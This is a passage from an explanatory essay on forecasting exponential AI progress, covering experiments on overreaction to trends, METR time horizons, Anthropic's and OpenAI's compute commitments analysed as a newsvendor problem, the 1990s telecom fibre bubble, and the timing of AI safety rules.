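| 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 77% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 100% | 99% |

In the top row, each value was independent of the last. After a value 40 points above the average, the best forecast was the average, but people's forecasts were about 18 points above it. In the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) also report that people overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

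Technical knowledge made little difference. In an experiment with 204 computer science and engineering students at MIT, the half who learned the form of the process, but not its parameters, made nearly the same errors as the other half. Drawing attention away from the latest value worked better. People overreacted less when the screen showed a red line at the long-run average, or when they had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. A chart of AI progress could do the same by always showing the fitted trend line next to the newest model.

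Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, went further and gave 124 students in Osaka the exact formula that generated the values they were forecasting, including all its parameters. The students still overreacted. When no part of one value carried over into the next, and the students had no other clue to the next value, their forecasts implied that 64% of each value carried over.

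Some of the students also received a private, noisy hint about the current value. They overreacted individually, but their median forecast underreacted. The noise in each hint was as large as the typical random change, so a rational student should have moved only halfway towards it. But the errors in about thirty hints mostly cancel out, so a forecaster who saw them all should have moved almost the whole way. The gap between individuals and the group appeared only when students had different information. When a new AI model comes out, everyone sees the same benchmark scores, so averaging many people's opinions may not cancel their overreaction.

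None of these series grew exponentially, so they resemble deviations from a trend more than the trend itself. A person can overreact to one surprising model and still underestimate where steady growth leads. The experiments also don't show that people overreact to AI news in particular. If the growth rate of AI changed in 2024, system neglect predicts that people will be slow to accept it. The experts who forecast in spring 2026 that METR's time horizon would double roughly every seven months, its old rate, may have made that mistake.

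### How early a response has to start

Waiting for more evidence is cheap only if the response is fast. Suppose a response takes L months and the quantity doubles every d months. During those L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To be ready when it reaches a level that matters, a decision-maker has to begin when it stands at only

2^(−L/d)

of that level.

| Lead time | Starting point, 4-month doubling | Starting point, 7-month doubling |
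|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the level | 74% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 30% |
| 24 months | 1/64 | about 1/11 |

A decision-maker who needs three months to prepare can safely wait until the quantity has passed half the level they are preparing for, but one who needs two years has to begin while it still looks negligible. Suppose an office needs 24 months to prepare for AI models that can do tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the office has to start when the horizon is 2.5 hours, slightly more than METR first measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. If it doubles every seven months, the office can wait until the horizon reaches about 15 hours, somewhat above METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

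Overestimating and underestimating the doubling time have unequal effects. If the office plans for a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, the horizon reaches 160 hours less than 14 months after preparations begin. The office is ready ten months late, when the horizon is six times as long as the one it prepared for. If it plans for four months and the true figure is seven, it is ready 18 months early. Which error is worse depends on the burden of preparing early and the harm from responding late. These differ greatly between a company that orders computing power years ahead and a government that writes a safety rule.

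The time needed to recognize the trend is part of the lead time. An office that waits for four more quarterly results before starting a 24-month response has a lead time of 36 months. If the quantity it tracks doubles every four months, the office would have to start collecting evidence when that quantity is at 1/512 of the level that matters.

### Complacency, panic and the trend

In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called "yo-yoing" between not worrying and panicking "a hallmark of immature decision making". He said the mature response is to stay calm while recognizing that the risk keeps growing.

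Someone who gives too much weight to each result will swing in this way even if their temperament doesn't change. To them, a quarter with no new record looks like the end of progress, and the next big release looks like the start of an explosion. Someone who plans on the trend grows steadily more concerned, even during quiet quarters. Amodei was talking about composure under pressure, however, and a calm person can still plan on the wrong trend.

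joelbkr reports that people rarely adopt the trend rule because an argument has persuaded them. They make their own guesses about AI, then notice that straight lines on graphs predicted events better. His account fits the forecasting contests, but it describes people who work on a trend that has so far continued. People who trusted a trend that ended would tell a different story.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues against judging AI's future by what it can do now. He cites a 2016 article in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. The list did not include answering questions, reading comprehension, programming, mathematics or generating images.

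Erdil applies the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from studies that found about 20% of work, measured by wages, exposed to automation, and about 23% of exposed tasks worth automating, which together give 4.6% of work. Lower costs make those tasks about 17.6% more productive, which raises total productivity by roughly 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but objects that the list of tasks AI can do will not stay the same for ten years. If the share of work that companies automate rose from 4.6% to 46%, the same calculation would give about 8%.

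But Erdil thinks extending the current trend works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't yet do. For those, he starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10^15 operations per second and 10^24 operations of training are enough for any cognitive task a person can do. Companies already have that much compute, so the missing part is a good enough learning algorithm.

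Erdil assumes that finding one will take somewhere between the compute the field has already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and the 10^45 he gives as an upper limit for evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

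This calculation gives a reason not to rule out new abilities, but it is little help in revising a plan, because its result depends mainly on the assumed range and a new model barely changes it. A trend line covers fewer tasks, but forecasters can check it every quarter.

### The case for adapting later

Trends sometimes break, and a forecaster who updates slowly will keep making errors after they do. Spain's economy grew by an average of more than 3% a year in the decade before 2008. It only regained its 2008 size in 2017, by which time continued growth at 3% would have made it 30% larger. A forecaster who gave each new year's growth rate a weight of 0.18 would have moved only about halfway to the new rate after four years. Anyone who had built houses or borrowed money expecting the old trend to continue would have suffered losses much sooner.

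Early commitments are also hard to reverse. A decision-maker who waits loses some preparation time but avoids committing to a response that turns out to be unnecessary or wrong. Waiting is the better choice if the response can be carried out quickly, a short delay would do little damage, or the next few results will be very informative.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend making reduced uncertainty about AI a major policy goal and relying mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over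 decades and advises policymakers to improve resilience and help the technology spread.

This advice can work even if capabilities grow exponentially, because both recommendations make it safer to wait. Resilience shortens the response. Assuming a four-month doubling time, an institution that can react in 6 months instead of 24 can wait until capabilities reach about a third of the critical level, instead of 1/64, before it begins. Better measurement makes each result more informative. If the scatter in the four-quarter example fell from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2, two quarters would give odds of about 90 to 1. But governments have to pay for resilience and better measurement before they know whether they will need them, so adapting later still requires some early planning.

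Narayanan and Kapoor say they are predicting the median outcome, and they do not give probabilities. A response designed for the median can fail if much faster progress is reasonably likely. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but says that this doesn't make it a normal technology. It also says that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons, such as the need to keep defences ahead of adversaries. People who disagree about the trend can sometimes agree on what to do next.

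### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company on the US stock market. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, and investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

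Someone planning on the trend would have been much less surprised by DeepSeek's low training cost. Algorithmic efficiency had been improving about threefold a year, so training a model to a given level should cost about a third as much a year later, even without cheaper chips. Amodei wrote that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier. By those figures, DeepSeek was only somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei had an interest in saying so, because his company competes with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out research, staff and earlier experiments.

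The trend in spending supported the same conclusion. Companies had used earlier gains in efficiency to train better models rather than buy fewer chips. Within about two weeks, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had set out plans to invest a combined total of more than $300 billion that year. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June 2025.

The investors who sold may have been rational despite that recovery. Nvidia's share price depended on many years of future profits, so even a small increase in the chance of weak demand could justify a fall. But anyone who took DeepSeek's release as evidence that demand for compute was about to collapse gave one result far too much weight.

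### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. A fault in the system that chose between versions of the model made GPT-5 perform worse on the first day. OpenAI had also withdrawn the popular GPT-4o, but restored it for paying customers within days. Some commentators concluded that progress in AI was stalling.

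METR's time horizons did not support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes on the task suite METR used for GPT-5. Doubling every seven months from that level would have given about 130 minutes by August, and doubling every four months would have given about 170. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, slightly above the seven-month projection and below the four-month projection by a factor of about 1.25, which is within the scatter assumed in the four-quarter example. A forecaster using a trend rule would have changed the forecast little, if at all, and waited for more models.

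The disappointment with GPT-5 came partly from comparing it with the models just before it. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who used each new model had already seen much of the improvement. Someone who went directly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have noticed a far larger change.

Progress continued after GPT-5, whose horizon on METR's enlarged task suite was about 3.5 hours. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.4 months. If METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is correct, growth over those six months was slower than the old seven-month doubling trend. The later results are therefore stronger evidence against a stall than for a new growth rate. An office that needed two years to prepare and expected horizons to double every four months would have had to start preparing for month-long tasks at about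 the time commentators were announcing the slowdown.

### Software shares, early 2026

In early 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office work, about $285 billion in market value disappeared overnight, Emily Chang said in her Bloomberg interview with Amodei. Investors feared that customers would use AI instead of buying specialized programs. Traders called the drop the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the term for software sold by subscription.

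An investor following the trend would have expected increasingly capable office tools, but could not have predicted the date of this release. If she thought AI threatened software companies, she should have lowered her valuations of them gradually over the previous two years. Cowork alone would then have changed those valuations little, unless it revealed something new about how readily customers would switch. The release may have been the point at which investors as a group noticed a gradual development.

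The trend in capability also doesn't determine who profits from it. Amodei told Chang that software companies would lose the advantage of having complex programs that nobody else could write, but could keep their customer relationships and their knowledge of particular industries. He expected the software industry to grow overall, with some big losers. For example, he said that if AI made ten times as much possible, existing companies' sales might still grow 1.5-fold. Their share of the whole would then fall to 15% of what it had been.

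Demand for Anthropic's products kept growing after the sell-off, and the company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. That growth fits the trend in AI use, but it doesn't show whether customers paid for Claude instead of other software or in addition to it. In June, Amodei still called the effect on software companies very hard to predict.

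## Buying compute before the revenue is known

An AI developer has to order most of its computing power one to two years before it knows how much revenue that power will bring in. Builders need that long to find a site, connect it to the grid and install the chips, and they want a firm commitment before they start. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Over 12 to 18 months, revenue that grows tenfold a year multiplies by 10 to 32, and revenue that grows fivefold a year multiplies by 5 to 11.

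Amodei calls this widening range of possible revenues the "cone of uncertainty". A company that buys too little compute loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much risks bankruptcy. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that in December 2025 Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. Both figures turned out too low. The research firm Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, a pace of about $68 billion a year.

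### The trillion-dollar order

In February 2026, Amodei worked through the decision in his interview with Patel. Anthropic had started the year with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, the run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. He could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, a $5 trillion commitment over five years. The table shows what happens if growth falls short.

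| Growth | Run rate, end of 2026 | Run rate, end of 2027 | Yearly gap after paying for the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| 8.9-fold a year | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| 5-fold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| 10-fold a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that no hedge could save the company even in the $800 billion case. He concluded that Anthropic could commit to hundreds of billions of dollars but not trillions, and would have to accept some risk of turning customers away.

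In his example, the company spends all its expected revenue on compute, which exaggerates the danger. But if it planned to spend only half, it would still owe $500 billion a year, twice its revenue at fivefold growth.

### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei also told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half to serve customers and half for research. Each dollar spent serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Because the compute bill is fixed, both the profit and the amount of compute left for research depend on demand.

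| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion (as planned) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it systematically bought too little compute. Amodei said no, because demand is hard to predict. In his example, the company makes money even when its forecast is exactly right, which supports his answer.

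Anthropic's accounts fit the claim about profit. The company had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but it already had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That figure excludes share-based pay and other non-cash costs. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic attributes partly to having bought the capacity long before demand surged.

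However, research did not lose out as the example predicts. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold, so most of the improvement came from earning more on each unit of compute.

### The newsvendor problem

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each unit of capacity costs c and brings in revenue p if a customer uses it, but nothing if it stands idle. An extra unit is worth buying as long as p times the chance of selling it is more than c. The seller should therefore buy up to the point where

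P(demand falls short of capacity) = (p − c)/p

The right-hand side is the profit margin on a unit that sells. At a 50% margin, the company should buy enough for the median forecast of demand. At a 75% margin, a missed sale costs the company three times as much as an idle unit, so it should buy enough for the 75th percentile, even though some capacity will then sit idle three times out of four.

These answers differ widely when the forecast is very uncertain. Suppose Anthropic's median forecast in early 2026 was fivefold yearly growth, to $250 billion at the end of 2027, with a typical error of a factor of four in either direction. Suppose also that demand is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. About two thirds of outcomes then lie between $62.5 billion and $1 trillion, or between 2.5-fold and tenfold growth a year. At a 50% margin, the best purchase is enough capacity to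 serve $250 billion of demand, which costs $125 billion a year. At a 75% margin, the best purchase is enough to serve $637 billion, which costs $159 billion a year.

The formula maximizes average profit, so it suits a newsvendor who can try again tomorrow better than a company that could go bankrupt. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much compute as it could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. In the example above, the company's revenue in that scenario is only $42 billion a year. The table shows how much demand the company could serve if it could spend no more on compute than that revenue plus any cash in reserve, ignoring its other costs.

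| Rule | Demand it can serve, 50% margin | Demand it can serve, 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| highest average profit | $250 billion | $637 billion |
| solvent at the 10th percentile, no reserve | $85 billion | $169 billion |
| solvent, $100 billion reserve, one-year contract | $250 billion | $569 billion |
| solvent, $100 billion reserve, five-year contract | $125 billion | $249 billion |

Without a reserve, a company must cut its compute purchase by about two thirds or more to stay solvent. A company with a 75% margin would then run short of capacity about 61% of the time, even though it had made no mistake in its forecast. Higher margins allow a larger purchase because the same spending on compute supports more sales, which is why Amodei said that margins determine how much buffer the company has.

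Cash helps too. Asked in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* why Anthropic needed to raise so much money, he called it "the buffer against this cone of uncertainty". A five-year contract weakens that buffer because the reserve may have to cover five bad years instead of one. (The last row assumes that revenue stays at the 10th-percentile level throughout.)

Idle compute usually has some value, which raises the optimal amount to buy. If a company with a 50% margin could recover half the cost of unused capacity by reselling it or using it for research, the optimal purchase under the formula would cover the 67th percentile of demand, or $454 billion. But the resale price would probably collapse if demand fell across the whole industry, because many companies would be trying to sell at once.

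### The quarter that grew 80-fold

Demand at Anthropic exceeded the company's plans within weeks of the February interview. According to VentureBeat, its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Amodei's figure of 80-fold annual growth comes from tripling every quarter for four quarters.

Quarterly revenue rose less steeply than the run rate. The table uses Sacra's figures from Anthropic's accounts, with the figure for the last quarter of 2025 calculated by subtraction.

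| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 | 4.6-fold |

By the third quarter, growth had fallen slightly below the fivefold rate in Amodei's bankruptcy example. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and the unpopularity of some of Anthropic's models. He also mentions claims that usage dips in summer.

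Revenue was still well ahead of the tenfold line, which would have reached about $42 billion a year by mid-August. But if growth continued at the third-quarter pace, revenue would be about $560 billion a year at the end of 2027. The trillion-dollar order could therefore have bankrupted the company even after a year that beat his most optimistic case.

Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the spring. Users complained about strict limits and poor performance, although Anthropic blamed three software bugs for some of the poor performance, according to *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic gained access to more than 220,000 chips within the month and doubled paying customers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool.

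Anthropic had also signed deals in April for 5 gigawatts of capacity with Google and Broadcom, and for up to 5 more with Amazon. Most of its new capacity was not due until late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei told Bloomberg that the market for compute is liquid and that a company with enough demand can get what it needs, though it "might just take a month or two".

Colossus 1 had spare capacity because xAI's chatbot, Grok, had never needed all of it. One company can quickly rent what another has overbought, but the industry as a whole still has to wait for new data centers. Renting late also costs more because short-term compute, as Anthropic acknowledges, usually has a higher price per unit.

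### What Anthropic had planned for

Amodei has described Anthropic's plan in three ways that are hard to reconcile. In February he told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but that its purchases would not "capture the full 10x a year". In May he said the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. In June he told Bloomberg that the company had been planning for compute to grow tenfold a year, and that tenfold was "what we expect".

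The May version fits best with the February one. A company can consider tenfold growth as the top of its range without buying enough compute for it. The June version makes tenfold growth sound like the central plan, but Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic might have only three or four times as much compute in a year. He may have meant tenfold growth in revenue, which can grow faster than compute when each unit of compute earns more.

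His defence of the decision holds under any of these versions. If Anthropic had bought for 80-fold growth and demand had grown tenfold, it would have had eight times the compute it needed. Even at a 75% margin, the compute bill would have been twice its revenue. But buying for 80-fold growth is an easy option to reject. If Anthropic had bought enough compute for tenfold growth, it would have turned away fewer customers in spring 2026, and the February statement suggests that it deliberately bought less.

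### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Anthropic committed to far more compute after the surge. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It has since signed about $245 billion more, including leases. Quarterly revenue grew even faster than the minimum purchase commitments in the first half of 2026 (5.7-fold against 4.8-fold), although the buying looks like a reaction to two exceptional quarters.

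Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ because they include different things. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that a higher estimate, $807 billion, mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic removed its own total from the public filing.

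Anthropic's customers have committed to spending much less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, which would cover about 2% of the payments it cannot cancel. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which passes part of the risk on to them.

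The contracts differ in flexibility. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. About $37 billion of that goes to SpaceXAI, which now owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic can cancel that contract on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Cancelling would leave about $66 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The newsvendor model doesn't include an option to cancel, and a company that can cancel a third of its bill can safely order more than the five-year row of the table suggests.

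### OpenAI's larger commitments

OpenAI has accepted more risk of buying too much compute than Anthropic has. In 2025 it announced partnerships for over 30 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. In a November 2025 post, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages about $175 billion a year, while the company expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion.

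Altman reasoned the opposite way from Amodei, writing that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that too little would do more harm. OpenAI was already limiting its products and holding back new ones because it lacked compute. Altman expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and argued that the company had to start immediately because projects of this size take so long.

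In newsvendor terms, Altman was claiming that a missed sale costs much more than an idle chip. That can be true for a company with high margins, and a developer that falls behind in research may lose future customers as well as current ones. But the claim doesn't address how the company would survive a bad year. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. It therefore depends much more than Anthropic does on continued funding from investors.

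The announced amounts also overstate what OpenAI was legally bound to pay. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said the companies had not yet completed a definitive agreement for Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, announced that September. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That figure covers a different period from the announced total, but because it is lower, it suggests that OpenAI had more room to adjust than its announcements implied.

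Amodei said in February that some companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were committing to projects because they sounded cool. He didn't name any companies, and he competes with the most obvious candidate. A company that has done the calculation can still decide to buy more compute than Anthropic if it expects more demand or thinks it can raise more money in a crisis.

### If powerful AI is close, why not buy more?

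Patel thought Amodei's caution conflicted with his forecasts. Amodei gives even odds that within one to three years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of a system as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Patel said he would gladly buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a country. If existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Because human wages total roughly $50 trillion a year, he argued, Amodei should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

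Amodei replied that he is less sure about revenue than about the technology. Once such systems exist, trillions of dollars of revenue might take one or two years to arrive, and conceivably five. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through trials, approval and manufacturing. He also said that research has diminishing returns, so a company that already spends $50 billion a year on it gains relatively little from spending more.

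He added that the industry is buying roughly what his forecast implies. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, with the amount roughly tripling each year to reach around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the median forecast with the bad case. Someone who gives even odds to an enormous rise in revenue within three years should have a very high median forecast. But the solvency rule depends on the 10th percentile, which barely rises if revenue could easily arrive two years late. Amodei can therefore be optimistic about revenue and still be cautious about how much compute to buy.

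Patel's objection is stronger against Amodei's longer forecasts. Amodei said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030. If he is that confident, even his 10th-percentile revenue forecast for 2030 should be very high, and Anthropic could safely order a lot of compute for that year. But with a lead time of two years, Anthropic can wait until 2028 to place that order, when it will know more. Waiting would hurt Anthropic only if competitors reserved the chips and power first.

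### When internet traffic "doubled every 100 days"

During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, the industry built for the wrong growth rate. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran a large part of the internet's backbone, claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report, and companies and investors used it to justify laying huge amounts of optical fibre.

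In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim against traffic figures from individual networks. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. The famous figure had been nearly true in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading to the public and traffic grew about tenfold a year, but people mistook that short burst for a permanent trend.

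By Odlyzko's later estimates, traffic on US backbones grew 13- to 23-fold, from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold.

Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so capacity grew faster than the length of cable did. By 2002 carriers were using only a few percent of the fibre they had laid. Prices collapsed, and both Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt that year, WorldCom after a huge accounting fraud. Traffic kept growing exponentially, and internet companies later used the cheap capacity, but this did not help the investors who had paid for it.

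Anyone who had planned for the growth in Anthropic's 80-fold quarter to continue would have repeated the telecom mistake. Yet AI companies have better evidence of demand than the fibre companies had. Carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so builders relied on each other's claims, whereas Anthropic has now published accounts. The fibre also sat unused, while Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. But an AI overbuild would leave less behind, because AI chips lose much of their value within several years, while fibre stays useful for decades.

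### Is AI spending a bubble?

Spending is a bubble if investors pay more than future profits can justify. AI could transform the economy and still be a bubble, as the internet was. Amodei made this distinction in December 2025, saying he felt "really solid" about the technology but worried that some companies would get the timing slightly wrong.

The best argument that there is a bubble is the size of companies' spending commitments. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest up to $520 billion in 2026. If Anthropic wants to keep earning $2.08 for each dollar it spends on compute, its five largest compute deals will require about $214 billion of revenue a year, roughly 3.2 times its third-quarter pace.

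| Yearly revenue growth | Time to reach $214 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (third-quarter pace) | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 20 months |
| 1.3-fold | more than 4 years |

Anthropic will be paying for most of these contracts in 2027. It could therefore absorb a sharp slowdown in revenue growth, to a doubling each year, with only a temporary fall in margins. Growth of 30% a year, though excellent for an ordinary company, would put Anthropic in serious difficulty. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expects the stock-market listing to bring in another $100 billion, so the company could survive some years of weak growth.

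Critics also point to circular deals, in which a supplier invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers during the telecom boom, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed. Amodei told the December conference that such deals are reasonable in principle because they let a young company pay for a data center as its revenue grows. He said they become dangerous when a company makes so many that it needs $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

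Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is only partly circular. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's services over ten years, so at least three quarters of that money has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue figures also depend on how resales are counted. OpenAI argued in spring 2026 that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high because it included money that Amazon and Google keep when they resell Claude. Anthropic does record its partners' cut as a marketing expense instead of subtracting it from revenue. It keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, but only 66 cents after marketing and partner fees are also subtracted.

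Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the claim that AI companies sell their product at a loss. In the first half of 2026, the company took in about $3.45 billion more in cash than it spent on operations and equipment. But suppliers had paid for most of its data centers, and the bills for new capacity had barely begun to arrive. Its 2026 profits reflect orders it placed before demand surged, when it expected less demand.

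Investors also cannot justify a particular share price from the accounts. They expected the listing to value Anthropic at $1.8–2.0 trillion, or 27 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anyone paying that price is counting on years of further rapid growth, but the company expects its growth rate to decline. Investors could therefore lose money even if Anthropic pays every compute bill on time.

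So far, the evidence fits real demand and too little capacity better than it fits overbuilding. But the 2026 shortage reflects forecasts made in 2024 and 2025. Most of the compute ordered after Anthropic's fastest quarters of growth will arrive in 2027 or later. Until then, idle chips or falling prices can't show whether companies bought too much.

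## Setting safety rules before the evidence arrives

Governments and AI developers that set safety rules have the same timing problem as companies that order compute. A rule takes months or years to prepare, and the capability it covers may multiply several times in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence, which may hold back innovation, or wait for enough evidence and risk intervening too late. Early rules may also prove ineffective yet be hard to remove.

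Research on the risks can itself be too slow. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, says it supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a study takes a year and capability doubles every four months, the models it tested will have an eighth of the capability of current models when it ends. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence about current models, though an alarming one would still apply, since newer models can probably do at least as much.

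### Why laws tend to come late

Teichman and Zamir argue in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022) that exponential growth bias makes the law systematically late. Politicians may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may understand it but answer to voters who don't. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that they can't prove the bias caused any particular delay, because the experiments tested individuals, not governments.

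Their main example is Covid-19. In a simulation of New York City that they cite, starting social distancing one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by the end of May 2020 from about 203,000 to 41,000. Starting one week later would have raised them to 1.4 million. Each week therefore changed the case count by two to three doublings. A quantity that doubles every four months would take nine to eleven months to grow that much. Harm from AI may not grow in proportion to capability, though, and nobody can count it daily as health officials counted infections.

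Teichman and Zamir mainly propose giving experts a permanent role. Their model is the UK's Climate Change Committee, which advises on the country's long-term emissions target and on a carbon budget for each five-year period, while elected politicians make the final decisions. Experts also underestimate exponential growth, but by less than laypeople do. In April 2020, researchers asked people how many Covid cases the UK would have by the end of the year. The median answer was 4 million among experts and 250,000 among laypeople. The outcome was about 6.4 million.

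They also see two roles for courts. Judges may find an early measure disproportionate because the threat still looks negligible, so they should consider that harsh early action may do less damage than gradual action that fails. And when a government is too slow, courts can order it to act, as the highest courts in Germany and the Netherlands did on carbon emissions.

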